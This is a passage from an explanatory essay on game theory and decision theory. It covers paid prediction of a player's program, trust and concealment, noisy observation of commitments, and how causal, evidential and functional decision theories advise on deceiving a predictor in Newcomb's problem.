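|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice predicts, then trusts or walks out | 18, 20 | −2, 0 |

Without the bottom row, Bob never does worse by defecting and does much better if Alice trusts him. Alice therefore walks out, and both get nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only their own choice.

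### Learning exactly what Bob will do

If Alice always paid for a prediction, Bob would always cooperate, and she would waste her $2,000. If she stopped paying and trusted him, he would defect. So in any equilibrium in which they do business, both must vary what they do.

Let d be the probability that Bob defects. Alice's expected payoffs are

- trusting without a prediction: 20 × (1 − d) − 100 × d = 20 − 120 × d
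- predicting first: 18 × (1 − d) − 2 × d = 18 − 20 × d

These are equal when d = 0.02. Let v be the probability that Alice predicts Bob's choice. Bob gets 20 if he cooperates, whether or not she predicts. If he defects, he gets 100 if she hasn't predicted and nothing if she has, so his expected payoff is 100 × (1 − v). This equals 20 when v = 0.8.

In equilibrium, Bob defects 2% of the time and Alice predicts 80% of the time. She expects $17,600 and he expects $20,000. Bob successfully robs her in 0.4% of their dealings.

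Defecting successfully pays Bob five times as much as cooperating, so he would prefer to defect if it worked more than 20% of the time. In Newcomb's problem, someone concealing their intentions from a perfect predictor would have to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. In equilibrium, however, Alice goes without a prediction exactly 20% of the time, so defecting earns Bob no more on average than cooperating. His occasional defections give her a reason to keep paying for predictions.

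Alice predicts 80% of the time even if predictions become cheaper, because that figure depends only on Bob's payoffs. Bob defects with probability c / 100, where c is the cost of a prediction, so halving the cost halves how often he defects. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the predictor's strategy stays the same as the cost changes and the other player's changes linearly, except at a limited number of costs where the equilibrium itself changes. In the loan example, one such cost is about $16,700, above which Alice would do better to walk out.

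Being able to predict Bob doesn't guarantee that Alice will do business with him. If she expects him to defect more than 90% of the time, even a $2,000 prediction isn't worth buying, so she walks out without one. Bob then gets nothing whatever he does, so he has no reason to become more honest.

### Learning only the probabilities

In the games so far, Alice can foresee Bob's act even if he chooses it by tossing a coin. The 2024 paper also considers a predictor who can't do this. Bob acts through a program, and Alice can pay to learn the probability of each act, but not which one will occur.

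Suppose Bob's program plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one third. Alice wins every round if she can learn its exact move, but gains nothing by looking if she can learn only the probabilities. Hiding the exact move protects Bob only if the program itself randomises. If he instead draws lots among three programs, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, Alice can examine the one he drew and learn its exact move even from the probabilities alone.

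A random choice inside the program protects Bob completely at rock-paper-scissors, but it ruins him when he wants a loan. Suppose he first offers Alice a program that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and she would still trust it after examining it. If the program cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth

20 × q − 100 × (1 − q) = 120 × q − 100,

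which is positive as long as q is above 100/120, or about 83.3%. To recover the cost of her prediction as well, Alice would need q to be at least 102/120, or 85%. But by the time she sees the program she has already paid, so she will trust it at any q above 83.3%. At 83.3% exactly, trusting and walking out are equally good for her, and the model assumes that she then does what Bob prefers. If she didn't, he would only have to make the program very slightly more honest.

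Bob therefore lowers q to 83.3%, which raises his expected payoff from $20,000 to about $33,300 whenever Alice trusts him. Trusting him now earns her nothing on average, and paying to predict him first loses her $2,000. So she stops paying for predictions, which leaves him no reason to cooperate, and she walks out. The result is the same however little the prediction costs, as long as it isn't free.

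Alice loses out because, once she has paid, she chooses the best reply to whatever she predicts. She could do better if she could bind herself to reject any program that cooperates less than 95% of the time. But once she sees that a program cooperates 90% of the time, trusting it is worth $8,000 to her and rejecting it is worth nothing. She faces the same difficulty as the person in the toxin puzzle, who can see in advance that there will be no point in keeping a useful resolution. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a best reply after every prediction limits how widely their results apply.

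The 2024 paper extends this negative result to a large class of games, those in which the person being predicted sees the predictor's choice before acting. In these games, paying to learn that person's probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium without prediction. The proof assumes that the person being predicted never chooses a response when another would make one player better off without hurting the other. The loan belongs to this class because Bob has no decision to make until Alice has trusted him.

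### Trusting Bob with less

The trade can survive if Alice has an option between trusting Bob fully and walking out. Kovařík and colleagues suppose that she can secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. This lowers the profits from cooperation but also limits what Bob can steal:

| | Bob's program cooperates | Bob's program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bob fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
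| Alice trusts Bob partly | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The program can't tell full from partial trust. If it cooperates with probability q, full trust is worth 120 × q − 100 to Alice and partial trust is worth 35 × q − 25. Full trust is at least as good when

85 × q ≥ 75,

that is, when q is at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The paper prints 88.3% here and 83.5% for the earlier threshold, but the payoffs give 88.2% and 83.3%.)

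If Bob makes his program less than 88.2% honest, Alice switches from full to partial trust, and he loses more than he gains. He expects about $29,400 from full trust at 88.2%, but the most he can get under partial trust without driving her away is about $14,300. He therefore has a reason to stop at 88.2%, where full trust is still worth about $5,900 to Alice, enough for her to pay for a prediction.

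When a prediction costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob uses the 88.2% program 92% of the time and a program that always defects the other 8%. Alice pays to look about 31% of the time, and then fully trusts the first program and walks out on the second. Otherwise she offers partial trust without looking. Her expected payoff is about $3,400 and his is about $17,200, so both do better than if she had walked out. But she expects much less than the $17,600 she would get in the original game, where she can learn his exact act. The arrangement is also more fragile, since it fails if a prediction costs more than about $4,800.

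The general theorem covers games in which the player can only cooperate or defect, and the predictor can walk out or choose among levels of trust. More trust must bring both of them higher profits if the player cooperates. If the player defects, more trust must increase the predictor's loss and the player's gain. At least one lower level must offer the predictor a better ratio of profit to risk than full trust does. In the example, the predictor risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust, and 100 to gain 20 with full trust. If the player also values full trust highly enough and prediction is cheap enough, some equilibrium with prediction is better for both than any equilibrium without it. The theorem also has some technical conditions about ties.

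Learning probabilities can also help when two people have to agree on a deal as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose between two deals and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If they do, Alice can either trust Bob or leave with a guaranteed payoff, which is 9 in one deal and 10 in the other. Opting out at the start gives a payoff of only 1.

Bob will again cooperate less, until trusting him is worth no more to Alice than walking out. Even so, she now gets 9 or 10, and a prediction can be worth buying because it tells her which deal his program has chosen. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap prediction helps both players in such games if they disagree about which deal is best and Bob loses enough when Alice walks out after they have agreed on one.

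### Who gains from a prediction

Prediction doesn't always benefit the person who makes it, or harm the person it is about. The 2023 paper includes a game in which the predictor is the one who suffers:

| | Bob chooses Left | Bob chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice chooses Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't predict Bob, he chooses Left, which gives him more whatever she does. She knows this and chooses Down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. If she can predict him for free, he knows that she will answer Left with Down and Right with Up. Left would then give him 1 and Right would give him 2, so he chooses Right, and she gets only 1. Ignoring the prediction wouldn't help her unless she could convince Bob she would ignore it. The original equilibrium still exists, but she can no longer count on it.

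The outcome is worse still in another example from the same paper, where Alice and Bob can each make 100 from a joint project and Bob protects the money with a four-letter password. Alice could steal it by guessing the password, which would give her 200 and Bob −10, but a wrong guess would send her to jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try. If she could buy a prediction of his password for less than 100, she would steal the money. Bob can foresee this, so he refuses to start the project, and both are worse off.

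The table compares these cases when Alice can learn Bob's exact act for almost nothing. It shows the equilibria in which she uses that ability. A win at rock-paper-scissors counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Without prediction | With very cheap prediction | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0, 0 | About 20, 20 | Both |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0, 0 | About 1, −1 | Alice |
| Left or Right | 2, 1 | About 1, 2 | Bob |
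| Password | 100, 100 | No project | Neither |

Secrecy helps Bob when his interests oppose Alice's. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the possibility of prediction never helps the player being predicted, whatever prediction costs. But when Bob needs Alice's trust, he can lose the deal by being unpredictable. Their main positive result concerns games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the player being predicted could publicly commit to an act in advance. In every such game, letting the predictor pay to learn the other player's exact act creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided the price is low enough and the predictor never has to choose between equally good replies that the other player values differently.

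When Bob needs Alice to trust him, he has a reason to make himself easier to examine, and even to pay part of the cost. In the loan example, he gains $20,000 if this brings the price of a prediction below $16,700 and trade begins, but further reductions benefit only Alice. If he subsidizes the examination, she might also keep some of the money and examine his program less thoroughly.

In the password case, both players want Alice to be able to check Bob's honesty without learning his password. She can do this if she learns only the probabilities of his acts, because a randomly chosen password then stays secret. Kovařík and colleagues show that a less powerful predictor can be better for both players, using a game that combines the password problem with the partial-trust game and lets Bob opt out at the start. Bob opts out if Alice can learn his exact acts, but if she can learn only their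 probabilities, both are better off than they would be without any prediction.

In some games, prediction should be neither free nor too expensive. The 2023 paper describes a deal that would be unfair to the predictor if she never predicted and unfair to the player if she always did. If either can refuse the deal, both benefit only at a price where she predicts some of the time. The 2024 paper proves that determining whether prediction will help in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

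All these results assume that Alice's predictions are perfectly reliable. Bob might defeat them by giving her an honest program to examine and then using a different one, much as the contestant who fell ill sent a friend whom Cassandra had never examined. Or his program might recognise when she is only testing it and behave well until the test is over. Kovařík and colleagues list both as limitations.

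### When the observer sometimes sees the wrong thing

Economists have studied less reliable observation in games where a leader acts first and a follower responds. If the follower sees the leader's act perfectly, the leader can gain by committing to it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that even a slight chance of the follower misreading the act can eliminate this advantage.

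Suppose that Bob acts first in the game with Left and Right. If Alice saw his choice perfectly, he would choose Right, she would choose Up, and he would get 2. Now suppose that she sees his choice correctly only 99% of the time, and is certain beforehand that he will choose Right. If she sees Left, she will conclude that she has made a mistake, and choose Up anyway. Bob can then choose Left and get 3, so her certainty would be misplaced. The only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random is Left and Down, where Bob gets 1, as he would if she had seen nothing. An error rate of 1% is enough to conceal a change in Bob's choice, because Alice treats anything she didn't expect to see as an error.

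Random choice can restore the advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, point out that Bagwell's result depends on considering only equilibria in which neither player chooses at random. They show that his game always has another equilibrium, with random choices, whose outcome is close to the one under perfect observation when errors are rare.

In the example, Bob chooses Left about 0.5% of the time. When Alice sees Left, she has a one-third chance of being right, which makes Up and Down equally good for her. If she chooses Down about half the time when she sees Left, Bob expects about 1.99 from either choice, almost as much as the 2 he would get if Alice observed him perfectly. As with the loan, Bob has to do the wrong thing occasionally, or Alice would have no reason to respond to what she sees.

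In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) reach a similar conclusion for games with more players. Except for special combinations of payoffs, a game with slightly noisy observation has an equilibrium outcome close to one it would have under perfect observation.

A small cost of observing the leader can remove the advantage of committing first, just as a small error in observation can. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that in many standard games, including models of firms that compete over output or prices, if the follower must pay a little to observe the leader's act, the payoffs are the same as if the act were invisible. The same happens with Bob's loan when Alice can learn only probabilities, but not when she can learn his exact act.

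These results may assume that people reason better than they do. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment with four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, which differed in how accurately the second player could see the first player's choice. Even experienced players did not behave as his result predicts. The first player may therefore be wrong to expect the second to dismiss an unexpected observation as a mistake.

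### When a change of plan can leak

A player may also reveal a plan without anyone paying to discover it. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) imagine two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, but being sued costs a much larger amount p, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma.

Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. Suppose a firm expects its rival not to sue unless it learns of a plan to sue, which it would do with probability ε. Deciding to sue is then worth r − ε × p, compared with nothing for holding back, so the firm should hold back if

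ε × p > r.

If suing brings $1 million and being sued costs $50 million, a leak probability above 2% is enough to deter a company from suing. Among individuals, visible guilt could have the same effect as a leak from the boardroom. Gauthier also called people translucent, but he meant that others could partly see their character, whereas here others may notice a change of plan.

Game theorists usually assume that if one player switched acts, the others would not change theirs. Halpern and Pass let each player have beliefs about how the others would respond to the switch. An act can then be rational even if another act does better against every fixed choice by the other players. An act is certain to be irrational only if it is what Halpern and Pass call "minimax dominated", meaning that its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other act.

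Holding back passes this test, because its best result is 0 and the worst result of suing is a loss of $49 million. One-boxing would pass too, since it can pay $1,000,000 while two-boxing can pay as little as $1,000. But passing shows only that some beliefs would justify the act. A firm that is sure its boardroom is secure, for example, has no reason to hold back. *Translucent Players* (2014) applies the approach to social dilemmas in general and shows that players will cooperate with some probability in equilibrium if they have suitable beliefs, including about leaks.

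A firm that secretly stopped its leaks could sue and gain $1 million, as long as its rival still held back. If both firms stopped their leaks and both knew it, the threat of discovery would no longer restrain them, so both would sue and each would lose $49 million. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might likewise benefit from spying on each other.

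## What the rival decision theories advise about concealment

A player can ask for advice about a ruse either before the forecast, when the ruse may still affect what goes in the opaque box, or afterwards, when the contents are fixed.

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. For $50,000, an acting coach will teach the player to behave like a one-boxer in the examination room. The predictor forecasts one box for 60% of the two-boxers who hire the coach, so s is 0.6. If a client takes one box after all, the predictor is right about her 90% of the time, as with any other one-boxer. The possible plans are worth:

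| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No coach, take one box | $900,000 |
| No coach, take both boxes | $101,000 |
| Hire the coach, take both boxes | $551,000 |
| Hire the coach, take one box | $850,000 |

Under CDT, hiring the coach before the forecast is an ordinary investment. It raises a two-boxer's chance of a full box from 10% to 60%, which is worth $500,000. The player would do better still to bind herself to take one box, and she should pay up to $349,000 to do that instead of hiring the coach. If she can't, she knows she will take both boxes later, so she should hire the coach. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, CDT recommends taking both, with or without the coach.

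Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, regard this change of advice as a defect. A follower of CDT who could rewrite how she decides would give up CDT for future forecasts and keep it for those already made. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that following a correct theory would give people reason to abandon it. Burgess and the philosopher James Joyce accept the inconsistency as rational. They have a point, because the player's situation has changed between the two rooms.

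Under EDT, the player should take one box without hiring the coach. If she had already hired the coach, she would ignore the fee and compare $900,000 for one box with $601,000 for both. She would therefore abandon the deception at the last moment and take one box, wasting the $50,000 fee.

Hiring the coach can also be evidence of something it doesn't cause. Suppose the coach's clients are mostly natural actors, whom the predictor would mistake for one-boxers 58% of the time without lessons. The lessons then add only two percentage points, worth $20,000, so CDT recommends saving the fee. EDT would still recommend hiring the coach to a player who was going to take both boxes and didn't know whether she had this talent, because hiring the coach suggests that she has it. If she already knew, she would learn nothing from hiring the coach, and the two theories would agree.

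FDT treats the plan to deceive as one more output of the player's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and an accurate model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum. The player has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, and the twin would hire the coach too. If the predictor's model includes the whole plan, a two-boxer with a coach has the same 10% chance of getting the million as any other two-boxer, and expects $51,000 after paying the fee. Even if the ruse works often enough to raise her chance to 60%, she expects $551,000, which is less than the $900,000 she would expect from taking one box without the coach. FDT therefore advises her to take one box without the coach, and gives her no reason to change her mind in the second room.

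### A ruse that is good enough

If the coach's lessons always worked, all three theories would recommend hiring the coach and taking both boxes, which would be worth $951,000.

Now suppose the lessons produce a one-box forecast for every client who will take one box, but only for 97% of those who will take both. Hiring the coach and then taking both boxes is worth $921,000, while hiring the coach and taking one box is worth $950,000. All three theories still recommend hiring the coach, but they disagree about what to do in the second room. Under CDT, the player takes both boxes. Under EDT, and under FDT if the forecast depends on her procedure, she takes one, because both theories treat that choice as raising the chance of a full box by three percentage points. That increase is worth $30,000, far more than the $1,000 in the other box.

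The theories agree that a good enough ruse is worth using, but they disagree about whether a player who has used one may treat the forecast as independent of her choice.

### A driver who detects lies

EDT recommends honesty in the standard problem only because the player doesn't know the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

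Once she is in the city, CDT recommends keeping the money. So does EDT, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. As in the toxin puzzle, a follower of either theory who foresees this can't intend to pay, so she has to lie. If her lie has a 1% chance of working, her expected loss is $990,000, compared with $10,990 for someone who would pay. She would need to fool the driver more than 98.9% of the time to do better than an honest hitchhiker. FDT recommends paying, so a hitchhiker who follows it doesn't need to lie.

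In the version of the problem with two transparent boxes, EDT recommends taking both when the player can see the million, so a predictor who foresees this leaves the second box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would therefore pay for a blindfold. She needs it to hide the forecast from herself, not to hide her intentions from the predictor.

Under FDT, the player leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a more extreme case. A player must choose between a left-hand box containing a bomb that will burn her to death and an empty right-hand box that costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it expected her to choose the right-hand box, and it left a note telling her so. FDT recommends the left-hand box because,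 if her decision procedure selected that box, there would almost certainly be no bomb.

Abram Demski, a supporter of FDT, replied that a player who objects to this is like a gambler who complains after losing a bet at excellent odds. This is a good defence of adopting the plan in advance, but a player who sees the bomb has already lost the bet and can still choose not to take the box containing it.

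### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a blunt question for two-boxers, which Lewis used as the title of a 1981 paper: "Why Ain'cha Rich?" The argument behind it is roughly this:

1. One-boxers leave with far more money, on average, than two-boxers.
2. Both want only money, and both know this about the averages beforehand.
3. A rational way of choosing should not predictably leave people poorer than another way that is open to them.
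4. So two-boxing is not rational.

Neal quotes Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who argue that one-boxing has "a better average return". They assume a predictor with 95% accuracy, but Neal notes that their argument works equally well at 51%.

Gibbard and Harper answered that the predictor rewards irrationality, so the one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that they chose well. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this reply by comparing Newcomb's problem to an imaginary world where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. People who don't smoke live longer on average, but nobody would live longer by giving up. Causal decision theorists say a one-boxer makes the same mistake as someone who gives up smoking in that world.

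Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison between a predictor and a lesion fails. They imagine offering a follower of causal decision theory two binding commitments, one to take one box, made before the forecast, and one to stop smoking, made before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first and refuse the second, so they conclude that a predictor must differ from a lesion in some way that matters. It does, but a causal decision theorist can explain the difference by timing. The commitment to take one box helps because it comes before the forecast, whereas a player in the second room chooses after it.

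Their other reply is that Newcomb's problem is fair. It doesn't matter to the predictor how players reach their decisions, and all they have to do to get the million is "predictably take one box". An unfair problem would reward a particular way of deciding, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

Successful deceivers are a problem for the argument from wealth, because players with a good enough ruse are richer on average than honest one-boxers. If wealth shows who chose rationally, then these players did. A one-boxer can reasonably reply that a player can't join this group just by deciding to, since she may not have such a ruse. But a two-boxer in the second room can likewise reply that she can't decide to have been forecast as a one-boxer.

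A reader of Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) suggested that a player needs only to seem irrational to the predictor. Schwarz agreed that the player should then take both boxes. But he thought she would in one sense be better off if she really were irrational and always had been, because the predictor would then very likely have filled the box.

### Whether the predictor models the player or reads a sign

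A more damaging objection to FDT concerns simpler predictors. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not run or represent the player's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, for example, the predictor could base its forecast only on where the player comes from. FDT would then seem to treat the connection between forecast and choice as a mere statistical regularity, like the one between smoking and cancer, and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most possible predictors are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to show its strength.

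FDT would also recommend deception more often. Suppose the predictor in the example judges only by outward behaviour, and R, s and the coach's fee stay the same. The predictor no longer models the player's decision procedure, so under FDT she gains nothing from one-boxing. She should hire the coach and take both boxes, for an expected $551,000. When the predictor did model her, FDT recommended honesty, for an expected $900,000. Another reader of Schwarz's post remarks that FDT can't treat the predictor as a black box, because the advice depends on how the predictor works and why it makes mistakes.

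Demski gave two replies in the comments on MacAskill's article. In the first, he accepts the result. He says that some situations are Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT, and that it isn't obvious anyone should take one box when the predictor's methods are so weak. MacAskill answers that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

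Demski's other reply is that there may be a reason why Scots choose as they do. For example, a tenth of them might have read a fairy tale as children that influences how they reason about the boxes. If the player is one of those readers, supposing that she reasoned differently may mean supposing that the others did too. This would connect her choice to the forecast, though Demski admits that a change in a tenth of Scots might not change the forecast.

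MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change too suddenly. If a simple physical process were turned into a full model of the player by tiny steps, FDT would have to switch at some step from recommending two boxes to recommending one. Demski answers that every theory based on expected value has such turning points, including CDT, whose advice can reverse after a small change in what causes what.

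The switch may come early for a player who is unsure how the predictor works. Let g be the probability that it models her procedure with 90% accuracy, and suppose that it otherwise reads signs that her choice tells her nothing about. If she has no coach, then under FDT the advantage of one-boxing is

g × $800,000 − $1,000,

which is positive if g is above 0.125%, or one chance in 800. MacAskill's objection therefore has most force when the player knows that the predictor only reads signs.

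Schwarz's more basic complaint is that FDT requires a player to suppose that her procedure gives an output it doesn't give, which is a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians reason from false suppositions to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked that way, the player could conclude that the opaque box is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They expect that someone can find one, since people often manage to reason about what others would have predicted if they themselves had decided differently.

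### One theory for both kinds of predictor

Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer whichever way the predictor works. On his account, it recommends taking both boxes if the predictor sorts people into groups, and only one if the player might be a simulation run by the predictor.

CDT here gives the same advice as FDT does on MacAskill's reading, but for a different reason. If a player is sure that she is the original, CDT tells her to take both boxes, while FDT still tells her to take one, because the simulation runs her procedure whether or not it is conscious. Both theories imply that the coach is worth hiring against a predictor that reads behaviour but useless against an accurate simulation.

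Neal hopes that once people see how a realistic predictor would work, they will find two-boxing obviously right. He suspects that uncertainty draws some of them to one box. Shafir and Tversky found that players in a prisoner's dilemma sometimes cooperate when they don't know what the other player has done, even though they would defect if they knew, whether the other player had cooperated or defected. That may explain some people's choices, but it doesn't refute the argument for one-boxing. A follower of evidential decision theory can accept that Neal's own predictor is only 77% accurate and still choose one box, because one-boxers average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000.

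### Teaching a theory to everybody

The two sides disagree partly because they don't share a measure of success. Arvid Sjölander proposes one in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would give people the highest average payoff.

If everyone followed CDT, they would all take both boxes. If everyone followed EDT and the predictor was accurate enough, they would all take one. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-box forecast. The average payoff under CDT exceeds the average under EDT by

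$1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000,

so CDT does better only if Δ is less than 0.001, the small prize divided by the large one.

A predictor that looks only at age and sex would make the same forecasts whichever theory people learned. Δ would be zero, and people who learned CDT would average $1,000 more than those who learned EDT. But learning a theory might change people's eye movements, body language or brain activity, and a predictor could detect that. If learning CDT instead of EDT raised the share of two-box forecasts from 10% to 90%, Δ would be 0.8, and people who learned EDT would average $799,000 more. This measure requires only an estimate of how much the lessons would change the forecasts, whereas applying FDT requires deciding whether the predictor is running the player's procedure.

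A theory that recommends choosing at random could do better than either rival theory. If its followers take both boxes with probability p, the best p between 0 and 1 is the one at which a small increase in p raises the probability of a two-box forecast by a thousandth of that increase. With Neal's majority vote among three replicas, this p is about 1 in 6,000.

A two-boxer could accept Sjölander's measure as a guide for the policy-maker and still take both boxes herself. MacAskill allows for this by applying CDT separately to acts and to kinds of people. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting can be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

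Sjölander also assumes that if two theories recommend the same act, the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under either. This rules out concealment, because "take both boxes" and "hide your plan, then take both boxes" recommend the same final act but may lead to different forecasts. Without the assumption, the policy-maker might do best to teach everybody a ruse, though it would be hard to keep something taught so widely from the predictor.
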